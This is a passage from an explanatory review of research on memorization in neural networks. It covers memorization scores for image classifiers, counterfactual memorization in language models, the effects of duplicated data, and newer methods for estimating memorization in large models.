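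Any one singleton is unlikely to have a match in the test set, but thousands of them can have many matches. A subpopulation with frequency 1/50,000 has an 18% chance of appearing among CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images. If 5,000 of the 18,099 examples with scores above 0.25 came from such subpopulations, they would have about 1,000 counterparts in the test set even without duplicated images. More than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found are below 0.4. The two images in these pairs look very similar but mostly do not come from the same set of photos. This is a judgment by eye, although Feldman and Zhang chose the published examples by a fixed rule to avoid cherry-picking.

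### Removing data and preventing memorization

Removing an example removes everything a network could learn from it, not just its memorized label. From a picture of a rare bird, for instance, the network may learn about feathers or backgrounds. The removal tests therefore measure the value of the data, while the theory concerns an algorithm that trains on an example without fitting its label. A more direct test would keep every example and limit memorization during training.

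In a similar experiment in 2017, Devansh Arpit and colleagues found that regularization could make networks worse at fitting random labels, with little effect on test accuracy when they were trained on true labels. They concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman and Zhang reply that Arpit's group used "memorization" informally, to mean fitting an entire randomly labeled dataset. Even with regularization, the networks memorized a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the true training data almost perfectly, so they could still have memorized the rare examples that matter for the theory.

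*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* limits memorization more directly. The method gives every training image a second, random label and adds an output layer that learns to predict this label from the network's internal representation. If the layer succeeds, the representation contains details specific to single images. A penalty then trains the rest of the network to make the random labels unpredictable.

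On ImageNet, this penalty lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. Since the average memorization score equals the generalization gap, the network memorized less by Feldman's definition and still predicted better. This shows that an ordinary network can memorize more than is useful. It does not contradict the theorem, which compares an algorithm with the best possible one. The gain disappeared when the network trained on smaller parts of ImageNet, which fits the theory because with less data, more subpopulations have only one or a few examples.

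On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy but left training accuracy unchanged. Test accuracy fell less on a version of the dataset with new test images in place of those duplicated in the training set, so duplicates explain part of the drop. But the result is weak evidence about how memorizing fewer labels affects accuracy, because the penalty widened the generalization gap and raised the average memorization score.

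### What the score leaves out

The random-label measure and Feldman's memorization score are nearly uncorrelated (0.08) across CIFAR-100 images. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* argues that Feldman's score measures generalization, because it depends on whether the rest of the data is enough to predict an example. Another objection is that near-duplicates get low scores even if the network memorizes them.

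The disagreement is partly about the word "memorization", which Feldman uses only for labels that the rest of the data does not determine. But the low scores of near-duplicates are a real gap. The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the issue of near-duplicates also proposed a group score, which would compare training with and without an entire subpopulation. This score would detect memorization of small groups, and Feldman and colleagues later showed that such memorization can also be necessary.

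Another reviewer asked for a comparison with leave-one-out on a small dataset. Feldman and Zhang call their estimators "essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out influences", but their paper does not include this comparison. The claim cannot hold for examples with near-duplicates in the training set, because the two scores differ by design on those examples.

### Must networks memorize useless examples too?

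The evidence that a learner also has to memorize useless examples is indirect. Feldman and Zhang found both useful and useless examples among the memorized ones, but this does not show that networks have to memorize both.

Some results suggest that networks can partly avoid fitting wrong labels while still fitting correct ones. When 10% of ImageNet's training labels were wrong, the random-label penalty reduced the fit to wrong labels, kept the fit to correct ones high and improved test accuracy. However, most randomly mislabeled pictures are probably typical ones, whose correct labels a network can learn from similar pictures. Feldman's argument is about singletons, which have no similar examples in the training set.

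Distillation gives similar evidence. It trains a small "student" network on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" network assigns to each class. In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) found that students memorized less than networks of the same size trained on the labels, and had higher test accuracy. The reduction was mostly on examples that larger networks memorize more than smaller ones do, many of which looked ambiguous or mislabeled. The students therefore gained accuracy while fitting fewer doubtful labels, but their teachers had trained on those labels directly, so the result does not show that distillation as a whole can do without memorizing them.

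### Where memorization happens

Feldman and Zhang tried to reduce the computation their method required by retraining only a network's last layer. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and kept its representation of each image, the numbers that feed into the last layer. They then trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets, which was 720 times faster than training full networks. The last layer has over 200,000 adjustable weights, so it could in principle memorize many labels.

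The shortcut failed, finding only 38 examples with memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full networks. It also found 457 pairs with influences above 0.15, but the two images in most of these pairs did not look alike. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorization happens before the last layer, in a representation that already places memorized examples close to others of their class.

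However, the fixed representation had been trained on every example, including those left out of the subsets, so the OUT models still had information about them. The new last layers reached 75.8% test accuracy, almost the same as the original network's 75.9%, while full networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3%. The experiment shows that a last layer has little left to memorize when the representation has already been trained on an example, but not how much it would memorize otherwise.

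*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* found that almost none of the random labels could be predicted from the first layer's output in a 12-layer image network, but about 70% could be predicted from the last layer's. Penalizing only the last layer made the labels more predictable in layers 2 to 6, so part of the memorization had moved to earlier layers. In a text classifier, memorization peaked at layer 7 of 12.

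Dankers and Titov's *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* also describes conflicting findings about where memorization happens in a network. Studies of image classifiers mostly locate it in the deeper layers, while work on language suggests that this does not hold for language models.

### Larger models and harder tasks

Whether a network memorizes an example also depends on the network's size. Lukasik and colleagues estimated memorization scores for networks of increasing depth, using 400 random subsets for each depth, each containing 70% of the training data. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to a depth of 20 layers and then fell slightly. Small networks cannot fit all their training data, so added depth at first raises IN accuracy faster than OUT accuracy. Once IN accuracy reaches 100%, only OUT accuracy can still improve, and the score falls. On ImageNet, the networks never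 fitted all the training data, and the average kept rising with size.

As the networks grew, more examples had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1. Larger networks can predict many atypical pictures without training on them, so their scores fall. But when a picture's label is doubtful, a better network may be more likely to predict another plausible label unless it trains on the given one, which raises the score.

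Lukasik and colleagues counted any change under 0.05 as no change, and found that memorization scores stayed constant for 24% of CIFAR-100 examples, rose for 18%, fell for 15%, and rose and then fell for 32%. These shares are uncertain because a score estimated from 400 networks can have a standard error of about 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, the share with rising scores was 30%. Still, a high score in one network does not show that an example is rare in the data.

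Larger language models seem to memorize more. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) reports that memorization is stronger and more persistent in the larger models of the Pythia family.

Memorization scores also depend on the task. Kozal and colleagues measured scores for the same ten classes of CIFAR-100 in networks trained on 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes. The scores rose with the number of classes, but so did the amount of training data. The researchers suggest that a network of fixed size has to learn more general features when it has more classes to distinguish, and that these features cover fewer of the unusual examples.

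Kozal and colleagues also applied the idea to continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. A common remedy is to store some old examples and keep training on them. They found that networks forgot highly memorized examples faster than others, but storing those examples helped only when there was room for many. With little storage, keeping typical examples worked better.

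### When memorization hides a bad rule

Memorization can also keep a network from learning a better rule. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, study data with spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in most of the training data but not in general. Suppose that most training pictures of boats show water and a few show boats on land. A network can recognize most of the boats by the water and memorize the exceptions, which brings its training loss to zero. Learning the shape of a boat would not lower the loss any further, so the network doesn't learn it and fails on new pictures of boats on land.

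This is compatible with Feldman's theory, which assumes that a singleton's label cannot be learned from the other data. In this case, the other pictures also show what boats look like, so the network could have learned a rule from them. Memorization does harm by replacing that rule.

As a remedy, Bayat and colleagues propose memorization-aware training, which uses predictions for each example from models that did not train on it. These predictions provide the same information as the OUT accuracy in the memorization score. Poor predictions suggest that the network would have to memorize the example. The method uses the predictions to shift the network's raw outputs during training, with the aim of making it learn patterns that also work for the exceptions.

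### Text classifiers

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on text. They used a small pretrained language model for three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic.

With the film reviews, Zheng and Jiang could measure how typical an example is, whereas Feldman and Zhang had relied on looking at pictures. The dataset rates each phrase separately, and a typical negative sentence contains few positive phrases. Among the 10% of negative sentences with the highest memorization scores, 36% of phrases were positive on average, compared with 23% for all negative sentences and 15% for the 10% with the lowest scores. Highly memorized sentences often praised a film before criticizing it, or the reverse. When Zheng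 and Jiang traced the scores back to single words, the words that contributed most were those that suggested the wrong label, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review.

Removing the 30% of film-review sentences with the highest scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

This supports the claim that atypical texts are especially valuable for training, but it tests less of the theory than the image experiments do. Zheng and Jiang did not look for high-influence pairs, so the results do not show whether individual training texts help with particular test texts. They also computed their scores with influence functions, which can correlate poorly with the effect of actual retraining. As a check, they ran the removal test on CIFAR-10 and again found a larger loss from removing memorized examples. This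 shows that their scores identify valuable examples, but not that the scores match those from retraining.

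## Counterfactual memorization in language models

Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, and most tests of their memorization look for such copies. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) describes two kinds of test. One prompts the model with the beginning of a training text, often 50 tokens (words or word fragments), and checks whether the model continues with the original. The other simulates an attacker who has no access to the training data and must find a prompt that makes the model produce it.

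Extraction tests mostly find text that the training data repeats many times. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that near-duplicates account for a large majority of the memorized content. A model may also produce a training text without having memorized it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which many models can do without having trained on that exact sequence. A successful extraction therefore does not show what the model learned from any one document.

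### From labels to next tokens

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, addressed this problem by adapting the memorization score that Zhang had earlier estimated with Feldman. Language models have no labels to predict, so the new score uses next-token accuracy. At each position in a document x, the model h receives the true text so far, and its most likely next token either matches the document or doesn't. M(h, x) is the share of matches. Counterfactual memorization is then

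mem(x) = E[ M(h, x) ; h trained on a random subset with x ] − E[ M(h, x) ; h trained on a random subset without x ].

The estimate is again the average accuracy of IN models, which trained on the document, minus that of OUT models, which did not. Many documents mention that Paris is in France, so a model can predict this fact without training on any particular one of them. If a detail appears in only one news report, only IN models can predict it. If IN models correctly predict 60% of the report's tokens on average and OUT models predict 35%, the report's score is 0.25.

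Averaging over a whole document can hide memorization of short secrets. A ten-token phone number in a 500-token document can add at most 0.02 to the score, even if every IN model predicts all ten tokens correctly and no OUT model predicts any of them.

### 400 models for each corpus

Zhang and colleagues studied the first 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) documents from each of three corpora, RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and Wiki40B (English Wikipedia articles). They trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each corpus, each on a random 25% of the documents. For any given document, about 100 models were trained with it (IN models) and about 300 without it (OUT models).

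| Corpus | Accuracy on training text | Accuracy on validation text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNews | 47.59% | 31.09% | 16.50 points |
| C4 | 44.21% | 27.90% | 16.31 points |
| Wiki40B | 66.35% | 49.55% | 16.80 points |

The average score equals the generalization gap, which is about 0.16 for C4, so training on a document lets a model correctly predict about one more in every six of its tokens, on average. The gap is almost the same for the other two corpora, although Wikipedia is much easier to predict.

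On RealNews, 85% of documents never had a counterfactual memorization score above 0.2 during training, but only 0.5% never scored above 0.1. Most documents therefore peaked between 0.1 and 0.2, so the models memorized nearly every document at least slightly.

This partly reflects how long the models trained. Each made 60 passes, or epochs, through its subset, far more than large language models usually make. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 so that the models would fit their small datasets well enough to show memorization. Scores grew with the number of epochs, rising throughout for 59% of RealNews documents and falling significantly for none. But accuracy on validation text began to fall after about five epochs, so much of the memorization arose while the models were getting worse at predicting new text.

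The experiment needed only a tenth as many models as the one on CIFAR-100. Separate groups of about 100 models produced closely matching rankings of documents, and the rankings had nearly converged at 192 models per group. One likely reason is that a language model makes many predictions per document, whereas an image classifier makes one per image.

### Which texts score high

Text that looks unlike ordinary English prose scored highest. A 1937 news item in capital letters scored 0.65, a page of greyhound racing results 0.63, and an article mixing Arabic and English 0.58. Reports of specific events came next. One about a Texas student's suspension from school scored 0.28. Notices about new stock options, which differed in little more than the company name and the prices, scored about 0.04.

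The hardest texts also had low scores, because even the IN models could not predict them. Many were badly formatted or in foreign languages. Scores peaked at intermediate difficulty, so a low score can mean either that a text is easy to predict without training on it or that the model failed to learn it. Language models fit much less of their training data than image classifiers do, so a text's difficulty is a poorer guide to its score.

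Scores also varied between websites. They were high for the United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, and for a site with television listings. They were low for a commentary site that often quotes other news articles and for a site that fills in the same template for every American zip code.

### Repetition lowers the score

About 38,000 of the RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

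The calculation for perfect substitutes explains the direction of the correlation, since OUT models often train on another copy. At r = 0.25, one near-duplicate reduces the score to 75% of its value without duplicates, and ten reduce it to 6%. The correlation is only moderate partly because this decline is nonlinear, documents differ in difficulty, and near-duplicates are imperfect substitutes.

Removing near-duplicates from C4 with a standard tool had little effect on the distribution of scores. The tool deleted only about 3% of documents and left many template pages in place, including placeholder pages for school alumni that differed mainly in the names.

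Repetition has the opposite effect on extraction, because a model is more likely to reproduce text it has seen more often. In the experiment by Meeus and colleagues, the model's answers scored 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, for records with near-duplicates and 0.07 for unique records, even though the duplicated records had lower counterfactual memorization scores.

Meeus and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the influence of every training example on a text, which can be estimated from the same set of models without further training. They divide the largest influence on a text by the second largest. This ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for records with near-duplicates. When both the score and the ratio are low, the model may have learned the text from other copies.

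Frequent text can score low even when no copies are left over. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on strings from an artificial grammar and compared three strings of different frequency, removing every copy of a string for the counterfactual comparison. The most frequent string was the first to count as memorized under a fixed threshold for how well the model predicts a string, but the last under the counterfactual comparison. It shared more grammar rules with other strings, so the model could partly predict it without having trained on it.

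### Influence on new and generated text

Zhang and colleagues used the same models to measure influence on validation texts. Most validation texts depended on no single training document, but some depended strongly on one or a few:

| Relation between the two texts | Influence | Training document's own score |
|---|---|---|
| The same article at an almost identical web address | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| The same wire story on two websites | 0.121 | 0.165 |
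| Two reports of one ice hockey game with slightly different wording | 0.067 | 0.144 |
| Two reports of one food recall | 0.036 | 0.209 |

The two numbers in the first row are equal because the texts are identical. Zhang and colleagues found no noticeable relation between the texts when the influence was below 0.02.

Larger influences generally came from documents with higher memorization scores, but the maximum influence dropped sharply for scores above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many documents above this score are low-quality texts that don't help predict other texts. Some may contain useful information that isn't relevant to any document in the validation set.

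These text pairs are weaker evidence for Feldman's theory than the image pairs. Most of the high-influence image pairs showed similar objects in different photos, whereas the strongest text influences came from shared wording. The text pairs show that memorizing a document helps when almost the same text appears again, but not that it helps with a wider group of similar texts. Zhang and colleagues expect larger models to also show influence between texts that express the same content in different words, and they propose testing this with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles.

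Zhang and colleagues also measured influence on 24,576 texts generated by Grover, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on RealNews. The largest influences were about half as large as those on validation text. In one of the stronger cases, with an influence of 0.18, a generated list of exchange rates for Azerbaijan's currency followed the template of a real one. They note that the sample was small and that Grover had trained on all of RealNews, while they analyzed only part of it. The measurement is also indirect, because it shows how much a document helps the small models predict Grover's text, not whether Grover would have written something else without that document.

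### Does learning language require memorization?

Feldman's definition of memorization applies to language models, but his theorem does not apply directly, because it concerns labels and assumes that all members of a subpopulation share one. The next token could count as the label of the text before it, but the same text can continue in many ways. Brown and colleagues' proofs about memorizing whole inputs are closer to language modeling, though they cover only simplified problems.

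Feldman and Zhang removed memorized images and retrained their models. Zhang and colleagues did not do the same with memorized documents, so their results do not show how much accuracy the models would lose without them. The fall in validation accuracy after five epochs suggests that much of the later memorization was not useful.

Training for too long also raises the score, because models get worse at predicting unseen text, which widens the difference between IN and OUT models. Ghosh and colleagues remove this effect with a stricter measure, contextual memorization, which compares a model's loss on a training string with the lowest loss that a model trained without the string reached at any epoch. A string counts as memorized only if the model predicts it better than it could by learning from the other strings. By this standard, Zhang and colleagues' models would have memorized less, since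 their accuracy on unseen text peaked long before the end of training.

Ghosh and colleagues applied the measure to models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and concluded that some memorization is unavoidable. By the epoch with the lowest average loss on new strings, the models had memorized nearly all training strings in a highly varied artificial language and a sizable share in a more repetitive one. This finding covers ordinary training and doesn't prove that every possible algorithm must memorize. Their alternative, which temporarily skips the strings with the lowest loss, reduced contextual memorization while keeping the average loss on new strings about the same or lower.

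In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a central condition of Feldman's argument, that the answer cannot be inferred from the other data. They wrote fictional job applications in which each applicant's portal number followed from six details in the file by an unstated rule. They varied the difficulty of the rule but kept the files the same. To test for memorization, they gave the model only the applicant's name and application number.

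Models memorized almost none of the portal numbers when they learned the easiest rule, but memorized more when the rule was too hard to learn. This supports the idea that models memorize what they cannot derive from the rest of the data. It does not show that memorizing helps on new data, because without the rule, one applicant's number doesn't help predict another's.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried to prevent memorization. They trained a reference model on one half of the data and a second model on the other half, penalizing the second model for every token it predicted much better than the reference did. On student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorization of personal details close to the level of an untrained model. Performance fell only a little even though the penalty applied to all tokens, sensitive or not, so most of what it suppressed was probably of little use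 for new documents.

### Scores from fewer training runs

The reference model also provides an estimate of memorization that requires only two trained models. If researchers split a dataset at random and train one model on each half in the same way, each document has one IN model and one OUT model. The half that contains the document is distributed like a random IN subset at r = 0.5, and the other half is distributed like a random OUT subset. The difference between the IN and OUT models' log-probabilities for the document is therefore an unbiased estimate of its subsampled score at r = 0.5, with log-probability in place of accuracy.

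For a single document the estimate is very noisy, because it also reflects chance differences between the two training runs and the other documents in each half. Averages over many documents are more reliable, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues mainly use them to compare ways of training. They score only the sensitive part of a text, so that averaging over the rest doesn't hide a memorized secret. In 35 comparisons, training past the lowest validation loss raised measures of memorization for the secret itself in 91–94% of cases, but raised measures averaged over all tokens in only 66–69%.

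In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used 25 training runs to study reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. If outcomes were scored only as right or wrong, the standard error of a pair's memorization score could be as high as 0.25. They used probabilities instead, which usually vary less, but they acknowledge that the variance may still be large. They also kept or removed all of a user's pairs together, so a pair's score includes the effect of that user's other pairs.

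These problems matter less for patterns across tens of thousands of pairs. The reward models memorized pairs with a clear winner more than they memorized close calls, which Verhoeven and colleagues consider a waste of capacity. The models also tended to favor long answers and to memorize cases where people had preferred a short one. In Bayat and colleagues' example of boats on land, the network similarly memorizes the exceptions to a bad rule.

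### Toward larger models

Repeating Zhang and colleagues' design for a large model would take far too much computation. Even with a single pass through the data, 400 runs on 25% subsets would require as much computation as 100 runs on the full dataset.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid retraining altogether. They split a training text into a beginning p and a continuation s, and count s as memorized if the model meets two conditions:

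P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n.

P(s) is the average probability of the continuation after thousands of random beginnings from the training data. A common name such as "United States of America" is likely after many beginnings, so it fails the second condition. For 50 texts and a model with 124 million parameters, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorization measured by retraining.

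In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, with 13 billion parameters, 55–90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under an extraction test failed the second condition. About 40% of sequences in a set where each occurs only once in the training data also failed it. However, the ratio measures how closely a continuation depends on its beginning, not how much training on the text mattered. A model that can count can assign a sequence of numbers a high probability after the preceding numbers and a low probability elsewhere, even without having memorized it.

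*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses saved checkpoints from a single training run. It takes a batch of texts that the model trained on at step g and compares the change in their log-likelihood with the change for texts held out of training:

effect at step c = (change for the batch from step g − 1 to c) − (change for held-out texts from step g − 1 to c).

The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally if the model had not trained on the batch. It estimates memorization in one actual model, whereas scores from retraining are averages over many runs. However, it gives only averages for groups of texts, not scores for single documents.

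The paper applied this method to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Some memorization appeared right after the models trained on a group of texts, then faded and leveled off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups showed no statistically significant effect, and the groups used most recently in training showed the strongest effects. A group's average effect can be near zero even if the model strongly memorized a few of its documents.

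*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the effect of adding documents to a late stage of training for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The released model served as the control, so the study required training only one new model. It formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. Adding a document raised its log-likelihood by 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, or about 2% in probability. The log-likelihood of scientific preprints left out of the new model's training still rose by 0.0421 per token, more than the 0.0232 effect of adding a preprint. Without the matched partners, this general improvement could have been mistaken for memorization.

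These methods extend measurements of average effects to models with billions of parameters, but none of these studies estimates a counterfactual score for every document in such a model's pretraining data. The most detailed results still come from Zhang and colleagues' small models, which made many more passes over their training data than large models usually do.
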